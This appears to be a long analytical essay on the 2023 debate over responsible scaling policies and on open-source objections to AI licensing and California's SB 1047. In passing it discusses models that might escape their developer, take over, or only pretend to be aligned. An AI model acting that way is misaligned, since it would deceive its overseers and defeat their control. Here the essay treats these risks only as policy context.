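An RSP skips the first step and starts from a dangerous capability. METR had given the example of a model that would let most people with any life-science degree develop a weapon about as well as specialists with doctorates can today. Campos asked why "most" mattered, and whether it would be fine if the model did this for only a tenth of them. Nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place without knowing how much harm it is supposed to prevent.

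Campos found the same gap in Anthropic's policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. In the policy, Anthropic called it "unlikely" that such a model could survive on its own outside the company. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the lower figure. By comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects core damage in a reactor design to occur no more than once in 10,000 years.

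Campos also saw no methodical search for risks in the policies. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima surprised engineers, and a developer that tests only for a short list of known dangers can be surprised in the same way, for instance by two abilities that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

Campos was harshest about the escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause". METR's suggested wording would let a company go on scaling if its rivals' scaling was dangerous enough and the company had tried everything else. Campos objected that every developer thinks it is one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would each say they must stay at the frontier to solve alignment, and Meta and Mistral would say they are keeping power from concentrating in a few hands. The company would have to tell the authorities that it was using the clause, but Campos doubted that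 this would deter anyone, because a state so inattentive that a private company has to come to the rescue would probably do little with the notice. He did credit Anthropic with adopting only a weakened version.

Campos is right about the vagueness. A promise to keep a risk "unlikely" is too vague for outsiders to hold a company to it. The comparison is weaker support for ISO 31000 itself. The standard tells an organization to set a level of acceptable risk but lets it decide what that level is, and a company in a race could choose badly. Campos conceded that risk experts from other industries, such as medical devices, consider these standards extremely weak.

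AI risk is also much harder to quantify than nuclear risk, because nobody understands how a language model fails as well as engineers understand how a reactor core melts. Campos answered that the nuclear industry started estimating risk in the 1970s, when it had few accidents to learn from, and became more careful by doing so. He had asked some forecasters and safety researchers how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year. Several answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. An informal poll of acquaintances can't establish a figure like that, and Campos didn't propose to rely on it. He wanted an independent body to choose a panel of forecasters and risk experts, who would estimate, for example, how likely China or Russia was to steal such a model each year, and would publish their method.

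### Scaling as the default

Campos also disliked the name "responsible scaling" because it implies, before anyone has run the safety test, that the company will scale and only has to decide how. If the experts he had asked were right, he wrote, "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate. He suggested "voluntary safety commitments" instead, with a notice at the top of the document that it was not a proposal for public policy.

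People other than the critics also had trouble with the name "responsible scaling policy". Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind RSPs, accepted that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not being "responsible", and that the word might give a false sense of security. OpenAI called its own version a "risk-informed development policy" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without much increase in scale.

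Nate Soares objected to more than the name in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). On the eve of the summit, he wrote that "there is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now", because any technical work that brings smarter-than-human AI closer carries an unacceptable risk. He would have been much less worried if developers had promised not to scale unless they really needed to, and had listed the signs of that need. Instead, in his view, they scaled by default, and the most conscientious of them gave vague conditions for stopping.

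Soares thought it was good for companies to start writing down when they would pause, as a first step toward not advancing at all. He considered capability evaluations harmless and possibly useful, since they might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary. He ranked Anthropic's submission first, OpenAI's close behind and Meta's last, but gave every company an F, adding that some had earned a much higher F than others. *On the UK Summit*, an essay published after the event, called it an excellent development that the biggest companies had all produced policies, because outsiders could now compare them and push for better ones.

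Soares wanted governments to do things that no company policy could do. He wanted them to limit the computing power that companies may use, track advanced chips, halt the development of better ones indefinitely, and appoint independent actuaries to estimate the danger from each company. In principle, each company would then pay the public a premium for the risk it imposed. He also wanted governments to decide in advance what to do if tests started to show danger, the companies said they could not safely continue, and small research groups were not far behind. RSPs don't solve this problem, because a company can pause its own work but can't stop a smaller competitor from reaching the same point a year later.

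Other critics objected to where RSPs place the burden of proof. Under an RSP, a developer may continue scaling until its tests detect something dangerous, whereas in most hazardous industries a company must first show that its product is safe. The two rules lead to the same decisions when the tests are reliable, but people already disagreed about whether tests could ever show that an AI model is safe, rather than only that it is dangerous. One defender of RSPs thought the burden should probably be on developers but hesitated to put it there, because the evidence of safety might come only from studying the larger models that the rule would forbid.

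The default matters even if the risk at each step is small. A commenter on Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), the fullest defense of the policies, agreed that the next generation of models would probably not be an extinction risk, but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the chance below 1% for each tenfold increase in computing power. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected 80 million deaths. Hubinger had said he would be very surprised if the next generation posed any substantial risk, but his statement covered only one generation, and RSPs were supposed to govern all of them.

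### Whether safety advocates hid what they believed

The dispute turned personal on 24 October, when Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, accused much of the AI safety community of privately believing that progress should stop while publicly backing something milder. Connor Leahy ran Conjecture, a London AI company that campaigned for a halt. He and Alfour said they kept hearing that a halt would be best but isn't feasible, so people should argue for what is feasible and avoid sounding extreme, without telling outright lies. They replied that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive.

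Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were the critics' newest example. When the critics told politicians that AI development should stop, they often heard that most safety experts disagreed and thought there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. They called Christiano the "loudest silence" and said that others were using his work to safety-wash the AI race. They wanted his organization and Open Philanthropy to announce jointly that a sane world would stop all progress toward human-level AI, and that there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die if this progress continued.

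Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He had often said that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build these systems later and more slowly, and the week before he had written a post about RSPs, regulation and pauses at several people's request. Hubinger wrote that he would press a magic button that stopped AI progress for 50 years, but he did not think it important to make everyone say so.

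Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that many of the accused did not hold the belief they were supposedly hiding. He himself thought that good RSPs, if a regulator required them, could bring the risk below 5%, partly by stopping development where necessary. He also thought "pause" was too vague for anyone to endorse honestly. It could mean halting large training runs while chip production continues, or shutting down the chip factories, and he favored the second much more.

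On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post appeared under the names Leahy and Gabe, a reader compared the situation to the minimum wage, arguing that someone who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as they don't conceal that they want $20. This seems right, but the campaigner would mislead people by calling $20 an extreme demand. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had come close to this on a podcast on 6 October, when he presented the company's policy as lying between two extremes and said that an indefinite or fixed-term pause "doesn't make much sense to me either". But Amodei was apparently stating his real opinion, so the charge of concealment does not fit him well.

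The criticism better fits METR's original page, which described RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. Readers could not have guessed from it that some of the people behind the idea wanted something closer to a moratorium themselves. METR revised the page two days after Leahy and Alfour's post. The middle-ground argument now appears under the heading "Broad appeal", next to a statement that RSPs are not a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". The footnote to that change links to Christiano's views on pauses and to those of Beth Barnes, who led METR.

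Leahy and Alfour's side was not fully open either. That month a truck drove around Parliament Square in London showing a video in which Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. The back of the truck read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". The campaign group behind it, Control AI, was anonymous until its website named a Conjecture employee as its director. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, took the truck as an attack on him. Others thought it simply quoted him as an authority on the danger.

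The word "lying" probably lost the post some support. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue about the same problem, a participant who had moved to Washington agreed that people who keep quiet about their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else. She had once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but working near government had made her more sympathetic to the people they criticized, and she rejected the talk of lies and cowardice.

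The useful part of the objection repeats the charge that RSPs legitimize scaling, and it holds even if nobody lied. If a legislator hears respected safety researchers recommend RSPs, but doesn't hear that many of them would prefer a global halt, the legislator will reasonably conclude that the experts consider scaling acceptable.

### The defense: a pause with conditions

Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of the condition for ending it. An RSP can state that condition and commit the developer to pausing until it is met. He thought that people who can't name any such condition want a permanent stop. He sympathized with them, but thought that even a permanent stop was most likely to come through an RSP with thresholds that nobody could meet.

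He described how this could go well. Companies promise to stop scaling at certain capabilities until they meet certain safety targets. For weaker models, they only need to show that the model couldn't take over even if it tried. For models that could, the policies openly leave the requirements blank, because nobody knows what evidence would show such a model to be safe. Governments then make the policies compulsory. By the time someone builds a model that might be able to take over, researchers may understand its inner workings well enough to rule out that it is only pretending to be aligned. If they don't, the law blocks further scaling until they do, and money that would have gone into scaling has to go into understanding models instead.

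On this account, a strict RSP amounts to an indefinite pause that starts later. Anthropic's actual policy fell short of that. The company promised to define ASL-4, its next safety level, before training ASL-3 models, but had not yet said what an ASL-4 model would need. *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, another dialogue from the period, gives a fair description of the result, calling it an "IOU on the most important questions" and "probably ok-ish". Akash Wasil, a critic who worked on AI policy, worried that advocates would defend the ideal RSP in argument while policymakers came away with too favorable an impression of the real ones.

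Commenters also disputed Hubinger's claim that pause campaigners had no concrete proposal. He wrote that nobody really supported the six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter, and one commenter replied that he did. Another proposed pausing until scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build such systems without a large risk of extinction. No one could turn that condition into a test in 2023, and the commenter thought this was why the proposal had to stay vague for the time being. Hubinger's own plan depended on a test of understanding that did not exist either. Soares doubted that regulators could ever apply such a test, so he preferred a plain halt.

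Christiano claimed less for RSPs. He thought very good ones could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold, which would still leave a lot of risk. A durable, enforced, worldwide pause that also covered chip production would cut it further, but he considered one unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger and did not want it to be the only option. He did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation, because some companies would probably never adopt them, those that did would probably lack adequate oversight, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He "would have significant reservations" if he thought RSPs made regulation harder to pass, but he believed they made it easier by showing legislators what companies already did, giving them something to improve step by step, and building support for the idea that serious precautions can be necessary. His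 impression was that people who knew more about policy than he did broadly agreed.

Karnofsky defended responsible scaling policies in *We're Not Ready* (2023), even though he wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making AI generally more capable. The pause would cover chips and algorithms as well as large training runs, and it might last for decades, with small steps forward whenever these were clearly safe. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if such systems arrived soon and on something like the current path. He also disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

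Karnofsky backed RSPs because he did not expect to get that pause and was unsure about the partial ones he might get instead. One concern was that if governments banned large training runs but let chips and algorithms improve, developers could jump ahead very quickly once the ban ended. One critic replied that the research group AI Impacts had looked for historical examples of such a jump and found none. Karnofsky would probably have welcomed an American law, with broad public support, that stopped training runs above the current size until there was a scientific way to limit the risk, even if other countries did not join at first. But he would have opposed a loosely enforced executive order that the next president was likely to cancel.

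Like METR, Karnofsky thought an RSP could attract people who considered the danger remote. He hoped for wide agreement that some test results would justify stopping, even if people had to argue later about which ones. Campos objected that this was a compromise with only one side, since the people who wanted more caution had clearly not accepted it. Karnofsky agreed that he had meant a compromise with people who wanted less caution than he did. He thought an agreement with them was the most likely way to make progress.

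One reader of *We're Not Ready* found its first half close to his own opinion and wondered whether Karnofsky's financial interests explained the second half. The post can't settle that, but Christiano reached much the same position from similar premises. Another reader thought Karnofsky had given up on a pause too early, because surveys suggested much of the public would support one. Someone replied that the public might support a pause on training, but not the kind Karnofsky wanted, which would practically dismantle the chip company Nvidia and cost many people their jobs.

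### Does a weak policy lead to a stronger one?

Hardly anyone in this dispute thought the existing RSPs were sufficient. When Campos published his comparison, a defender complained that nearly all of it was spent proving a point both sides already accepted. The two sides disagreed about whether a weak policy makes a stronger one more or less likely.

Hubinger thought that using political influence increases it. Political scientists have found that American presidents who get bills through Congress go on to get more through, and he expected a successful first step on AI to lead to further steps in the same way. Governments are good at dealing with an industry in which four-fifths of the companies follow a standard and the rest do not. Once a regulator exists, legislators can easily give it more to do and seldom abolish it. He also expected repeated opportunities to legislate as AI became more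 important to the economy.

Campos thought there would not be time to make a weak framework stricter. Laws take years to revise, and he asked for one example, in any industry, of a safety framework that had become much stricter within five years. He could think of aviation, but there it had taken decades and many crashes. He also expected policymakers to have trouble telling a strong RSP from a weak one, because the differences are in the details and nobody had quantified the risk. He expected companies to promote the weak kind, and thought it would be popular because it would seem to let a country have safety without giving up any progress.

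The evidence on both sides was thin. Presidents who are popular, or whose party controls Congress, pass more bills both early and late in their terms, so their record does not show that one victory causes the next. It is also unclear who gains influence from an RSP. If a legislature praises Anthropic's policy, the influence may go to Anthropic, and the people who wanted a stricter law may be no better off. Hubinger's point about regulators is stronger, but it applies only once a law has created a regulator, and the critics feared that RSPs would prevent or weaken that law. Campos inferred a general rule from a few months' reading about other industries. Karnofsky correctly replied that a single company can revise its policy much faster than an industry can revise a standard, but a company can weaken its policy just as quickly.

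The voluntary ethical principles that technology companies adopted in 2018 are a closer precedent than any that either side used. Critics also called those principles a way to hold off regulation. The European Union still adopted its AI Act in 2024, so voluntary promises evidently don't rule out a binding law. The US Congress had passed nothing comparable by then, but it's hard to say whether the promises made a law less likely, since Congress had many other reasons not to act.

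Karnofsky had a more direct answer to the worry that governments would treat RSPs as enough. If there was strong political support for going beyond what the companies wanted, he argued, legislators would treat the companies' standard as a minimum. If there wasn't, having conditional pauses in the industry's standard was a real gain. The RSP did no harm in either case. The weakness of this argument is that it assumes political support is fixed, whereas Campos, Leahy and Alfour claimed that RSPs would reduce that support by reassuring people who might otherwise have demanded more.

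His own forecast also weakens his defense. He saw a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years, and wrote that in that case there would be no realistic way to have adequate protection ready. A strategy of starting roughly and improving through experience works better the more slowly AI develops, so it would do worst in the short scenario that alarmed him most. This would be a good reason to prefer a pause if one could have been arranged within those same few years, but the critics did not show how. Soares listed what governments should do without explaining what would lead them to do it. Leahy and Alfour thought honesty would change what was politically possible, but offered little evidence beyond polls and the growing respectability of the subject.

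The choice therefore depended on how many chances there would be to pass a serious law and whether the policies would reassure legislators or educate them, neither of which anyone could estimate well in 2023. The defenders' approach was reasonable if there would be several chances, even if the first RSPs were poor, but it was a gamble if there would be only one.

### What each side predicted

The participants did commit themselves to expectations that later events could confirm or contradict.

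- METR thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outside criticism and practical experience would then improve the policies, and regulators could draw on them and on the people who had run them.
- Hubinger expected further openings for legislation to follow each other quickly, so that a good but insufficient first law would not be the last.
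- Christiano expected RSPs to make effective regulation more likely. He also thought that clear signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe did.
- Karnofsky, in *We're Not Ready*, expected governments to treat an industry standard as a minimum wherever the public wanted more than companies offered.
- Campos expected that companies would not adopt ambitious policies unless governments made them. They would push for the weak version, on the grounds that a pause was unrealistic and would hurt innovation or help foreign rivals.
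- MIRI's Soares expected that the problems the tests uncovered would not be easy to fix, and that careful observers would eventually see that current methods cannot scale safely to AI much smarter than people.
- Leahy and Alfour expected honest, coordinated opposition to buy far more time than any scaling policy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that Anthropic's security commitments would ever make the company stop scaling, since it could carry out the items on its list and continue. Traders on a prediction market gave a 35% chance that the commitments would force a pause of at least a month.

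METR's hope about adoption is the easiest to check. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published policies by December of that year. That count does not measure the policies' strength, which was the subject of Campos's complaint. Leahy and Alfour's prediction may never be tested, because the joint statement they asked for did not appear in 2023, and nobody can observe what legislators would have done after reading it.

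## Open-source developers on compliance costs, 2023–2024

Unlike the critics of responsible scaling policies, who wanted tighter limits than the companies would accept, many open-source developers and their investors wanted looser ones. They feared that licenses and mandatory safety tests would leave AI to the few companies that could afford them. This entrenchment argument was first seriously tested in the United States in 2024, when California's legislature passed a safety bill called SB 1047.

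### A fixed cost and an impossible duty

A fixed cost is the same whatever a company's size. In an example with invented numbers, a law requires every AI developer to spend $2 million a year on tests, auditors and lawyers. This takes 20% of the budget of a developer with $10 million a year for training models, and 0.2% of the budget of one with $1 billion. The large company could outspend the small one 100 to 1 before the law. Afterward it has $998 million against $8 million, or about 125 to 1.

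Real compliance costs are only partly fixed. Bigger models may need longer tests and tighter security, and if the whole cost rose in proportion to the budget, the ratio would stay at 100 to 1. The argument applies to costs that don't shrink with the company, such as legal advice, a written safety plan and the first specialist who can run the tests.

Legislators can deal with this by exempting small developers. If the same law applies only to budgets above $100 million, the shares change as follows.

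| Annual training budget | Share lost if the law covers everyone | Share lost if it covers only budgets above $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | none |
| $100 million | 2% | none |
| $125 million | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With the exemption, compliance can take at most 2% of a company's budget, which is the compliance cost divided by the threshold. The share is highest for a challenger that has just passed the threshold. If it planned to spend $101 million, it would have $99 million left after compliance, so it would do better to spend $100 million and stay exempt. This distorts spending decisions, but the effect is small compared with the cost of competing.

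The other half of the objection concerns control. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model after release. A developer who has published the weights can't do any of these, so no amount of spending would let them comply with a law that requires developers to keep control of a released model.

A size exemption doesn't help small developers much if they build on a large company's models. The best-known publisher of open weights in 2023 and 2024 was Meta, which could easily pay for tests and would be above any plausible size threshold. If a law made Meta stop publishing weights, small developers who build on its models would lose them, even if they were exempt themselves.

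### The licensing proposals of 2023

Open-source developers were reacting to proposals for a government license. The best known came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records that when Senator John Kennedy asked what rules to write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also wanted models to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and audits by independent experts. This was close to the end point of Karnofsky's Playbook, which came out the following month.

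Altman told the senators that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warned against a burden that his company could handle "but a smaller one couldn't". He wanted a lighter framework, though still with some rules, for startups, researchers and open-source projects. Critics nevertheless remember his testimony as a plea for protection from competitors, which is the opposite of what he asked for.

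How much room this left small developers depended on which models needed a license. Altman thought a threshold based on compute, the amount of computation used in training, would be easiest to write, but he preferred one based on capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. Under a compute threshold, developers know in advance whether the law covers them, and few can afford to cross it. A capability threshold could cover even a cheap model, and its developer might have to pay for tests just to find out whether it did.

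Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor who had sold an AI company to Uber, also favored something like the drug-approval process. But he warned the same senators about regulatory capture, in which the government appears to act, "nothing really happens", and the burden keeps out small companies. His warning combined both forms of the capture claim, since a rule can be too weak to protect the public and still too expensive for a startup. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed licensing and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones, rather than the technology itself.

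Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and earned only enough for health insurance. But rules that made closed release the norm would have suited his company, which already worked that way. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that OpenAI offered its most powerful models as services "in part to protect its intellectual property".

People outside the industry, with no product to protect, also asked for licenses. *Certified Safe* (2024), a later proposal for government approval of models, cites Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, and a framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Matheny went further than Altman on open release. He told the Senate that the government should be able to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and level of capability.

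In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed safety standards, reporting duties and ways to enforce both. Its 24 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, suggested that developers might need a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps even to develop one. They thought licensing might be excessive for the models of the time, and considered it justified only for AI with a real potential for large-scale harm.

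One of Anderljung and colleagues' three reasons for regulating was that models spread. In February 2023, Meta had offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues called open-sourcing "an important public good", but thought developers should perhaps hold back potentially dangerous capabilities until they could show that release was safe. They also recommended that developers be able to withdraw a model quickly, which is impossible once its weights are published. They suggested, for example, not open-sourcing a model until that seemed safe enough.

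They anticipated the complaint about costs and suggested subsidies for smaller organizations. They also acknowledged that licensing could centralize power and that regulators who depend on industry expertise might end up favoring industry. In the invented example, a $2 million subsidy would give the small developer its 20% back, but developers still could not control weights they had already published.

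### The case for openness

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which offers free courses and software for training AI models, wrote the most detailed reply. He had received an early copy of *Frontier AI Regulation* to look for its weaknesses. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) started from the claim that nobody can guarantee that people won't misuse a general-purpose model, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. He argued that a regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to deny people direct access to the model and let them use it only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT.

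The people who still have the whole model can then retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to build the next one, while everyone else gets the restricted version. Howard argued that if AI becomes extremely powerful, this difference in power becomes intolerable, and everyone outside will try to buy, steal or fight their way in. In his view, the license would therefore cause the kind of catastrophe its supporters wanted to prevent.

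Compliance costs hardly matter to Howard's argument. He thought that if AI progress levels off, licensing might let some companies capture a fairly valuable market. "That would be a shame, but we can live with it," he wrote. His main objection applies to a future in which AI is enormously powerful, which is also when publishing the weights would be most dangerous.

He wanted governments to regulate the use of AI instead of its development. People who caused harm with a model would be liable, companies would disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and places such as chemical laboratories would get better protection. He reasoned that developing a model can't be harmful in itself because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But publishing a model is a further step, and once the weights are out, the law can only be enforced against users one at a time. Liability will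 make institutions such as hospitals careful, but it will do little to deter someone planning a massacre.

Howard answered that most people are not malicious, and that a society can defend itself better when everyone has powerful models than when only a few companies do. He was thinking of open-source software, where many outsiders find and report flaws. The analogy works well for a bug that a programmer can fix overnight, but less well for a new pathogen, because a vaccine takes months. Anderljung and colleagues listed the balance between attack and defense among their uncertainties. Much of the disagreement depends on that balance, which neither side could measure in 2023.

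Howard also doubted that controls would work. Thieves can copy weights in moments, and volunteers might train a large model together on gaming computers, so serious enforcement would require a government to monitor everyone's machines. But if controls are that easy to evade, they also can't confine AI to a few companies. Howard replied that rich companies and criminals would get the full models, and only law-abiding people of ordinary means would go without. He thought there was time to find something better, and cited a forecast, which now looks much less plausible, that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%.

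Five months after the essay, Howard (2023) announced in *A new old kind of R&D lab* that he had launched Answer.AI, a company to make products based on AI research, with $10 million from the venture capital firm Decibel. Eric Ries, his close collaborator on the essay, was the founding director. Both men then had a financial interest in cheap access to good models, although Howard had already given away courses and software for years.

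The investor Marc Andreessen was blunter in June 2023. He told a podcast that he wrote his 7,000-word essay, "Why AI will save the world", because "a hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023). The essay includes the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Andreessen's Baptists are the people spreading a moral panic about AI, and his bootleggers are those who take advantage of it. In a dispute over licenses, the obvious bootlegger is a large company that could get a license when its smaller rivals could not.

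Andreessen's firm makes its money from startups, so by the same reasoning he had a financial motive to oppose regulation. His account suggests that the largest developers will support a strict bill when someone writes one.

In the autumn of 2023, around the time of the British AI summit, a much broader group signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which drew 1,821 signatures. The signatories called openness "an antidote, not a poison". They accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition.

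Many of the signatories had money at stake. They included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Arthur Mensch and Cédric O of the French startup Mistral (whose lobbying in Europe is described earlier), Andrew Ng of AI Fund, and people from the model-sharing company Hugging Face and Andreessen's firm. Mozilla itself was investing in AI for its products and had set up a research lab, though it told the Senate that binding rules should be part of the answer.

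But Abeba Birhane and AI Now's Amba Kak also signed, and their complaint about the big companies is that they escape regulation. They could join Meta because the statement did not settle how developers should manage and release open models, an issue on which the signatories said they disagreed. The statement is good evidence that people with no commercial stake also distrusted tight corporate control of AI, but it is not evidence about compliance costs. In March 2024, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology made a narrower request, asking the White House and Congress for "great caution" before regulating the publication of open models.

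### Marginal risk

This camp produced a useful measure of the danger of open release, called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defined it as the harm people can deliberately do with an open model beyond what they could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. If a model explains how to make a poison but a library book does too, the model's marginal risk is small even though the poison is deadly.

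*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the record of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the framework's six steps: specifying the threat, estimating the existing risk without open models, describing the existing defenses, giving evidence that publishing the weights adds risk, assessing how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and stating the assumptions and uncertainties.

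Criminals already send fraudulent emails in bulk, for example, and email providers already filter them by the sender's behavior as well as the wording. An open model may write better messages, but to show that it adds risk, an analyst would also have to show that more of them get past the filters and fool people, and that closed models would not have written them anyway.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven common kinds of misuse and found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several of them. They thought the risk was low in some cases, including the automated search for software flaws, because people already had experience defending against it from earlier waves of digital technology. They also expected the answer to change as models and defenses improved, and asked for more studies. Weak evidence of a risk doesn't show that the risk is low, which matters more for model weights than for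 most products because nobody can recall weights once they are released.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog", in which many small increases add up to a large one. If each new release makes misuse 5% more dangerous than whatever is already available, fifteen releases double the danger (1.05 to the fifteenth power is about 2.08), though no single release looks alarming. The method is also most lenient just after someone has made the mistake of publishing a dangerous model, because the next equally dangerous one adds almost no risk. The report proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first and measuring against that. Simeon Campos had complained that responsible scaling policies lacked such a level too.

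On the economic half of the argument, the same report says that nobody had good evidence on whether open-weight releases increase or reduce competition. Openness lets small companies build on models they could not afford to train, but it also lets a large company like Meta give away what a smaller developer is trying to sell.

### SB 1047

With State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, these arguments became questions about the bill's wording. It covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. No available model met the threshold when the bill reached its final votes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024).

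A model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds to be covered, which would have protected small companies as computing got cheaper. If the price of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $50 million, a startup that could afford them would still have been exempt. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but according to Inside Global Tech it could not have changed the $100 million floor, which would only have risen with inflation. The drawback is that a cheaper model with the same abilities would also have been exempt.

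The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut a covered model down fully before training it. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state. The bill did not require a license, so it was milder in that respect than Altman's proposal to the Senate.

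The bill's early wording would have given open-source developers a nearly impossible duty. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the "hazardous capabilities" it covered included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage and help with weapons that could cause mass casualties. The definition included abilities that would appear only after fine-tuning, so the developer of a published model would have had to vouch for every version that other people might make of it.

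Howard sent the bill's authors a personal submission in April, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). In June, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) argued that the bill would fail because it regulated models, and that legislators should instead regulate the systems people build from them. He later added that the Assembly's privacy committee had told him the problem came from an error in a definition, and that the original definitions had been meant to cover systems. Ng's newsletter still called the bill an attack on open source in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*.

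Wiener amended the bill several times. A mid-2024 version, analyzed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, already had the $100 million floor but would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state government to oversee developers. The final bill replaced the division with a Board of Frontier Models, which included independent experts and would have advised on thresholds. It also limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, so Meta would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers.

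Under the bill's final rule on fine-tuning, someone who modified a covered model became responsible for the result only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that threshold, they had no duties. But the modified copy still counted as a derivative of the original, and its dangers remained a concern for the original developer. For a company like Meta, the amendments replaced a duty that was impossible to meet with a legal risk that was hard to estimate.

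*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's supporters, said that developers could open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked the most hazardous abilities. The difficulty of doing this would have depended on the tests. A lawyer at Meta could fairly have asked how anyone can establish that no outsider with $9 million will ever modify a model to advise on weapons. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, pointed out in an 80,000 Hours interview about it that ordinary law doesn't excuse harm because a computer caused it. A careless developer might therefore face a lawsuit with or without SB 1047.

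Neither side had an estimate of compliance costs that the other accepted. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a blog post, called the cost of testing trivial compared with the cost of training. As a rough check, the floor for coverage was $100 million in training costs, so testing and paperwork would have had to cost $5 million per model to equal even 5% of the cheapest covered training run. Liability for a catastrophe could cost far more, but it isn't a fixed cost, and large companies would face it too. The objection that compliance costs would burden small companies therefore had little force against the final text, except where those companies depended on someone else's open model.

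### Who supported the bill, and who opposed it

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which worked on AI risk, young people's interests and economic policy respectively. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener also described the amended version as light-touch. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training its own large models, came out in favor of the bill in August.

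Most of the industry opposed California's AI bill. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, which said it preferred federal rules. Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm also opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred. After the August amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company wasn't certain.

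In 2024 two of the three leading closed developers opposed the bill, and the third supported it only after asking for a weaker one. The strict-rules form of the capture claim predicts nearly the reverse, that incumbents will ask for demanding rules.

The test is flawed because SB 1047 exempted startups, so a company that wanted protection from small competitors had little reason to support it. But the bill would have given OpenAI and Google an advantage over Meta, the large rival that published its model weights and would have been responsible for other people's modified versions. Neither OpenAI nor Google supported the bill, which is modest evidence that they cared more about avoiding obligations than about burdening a competitor.

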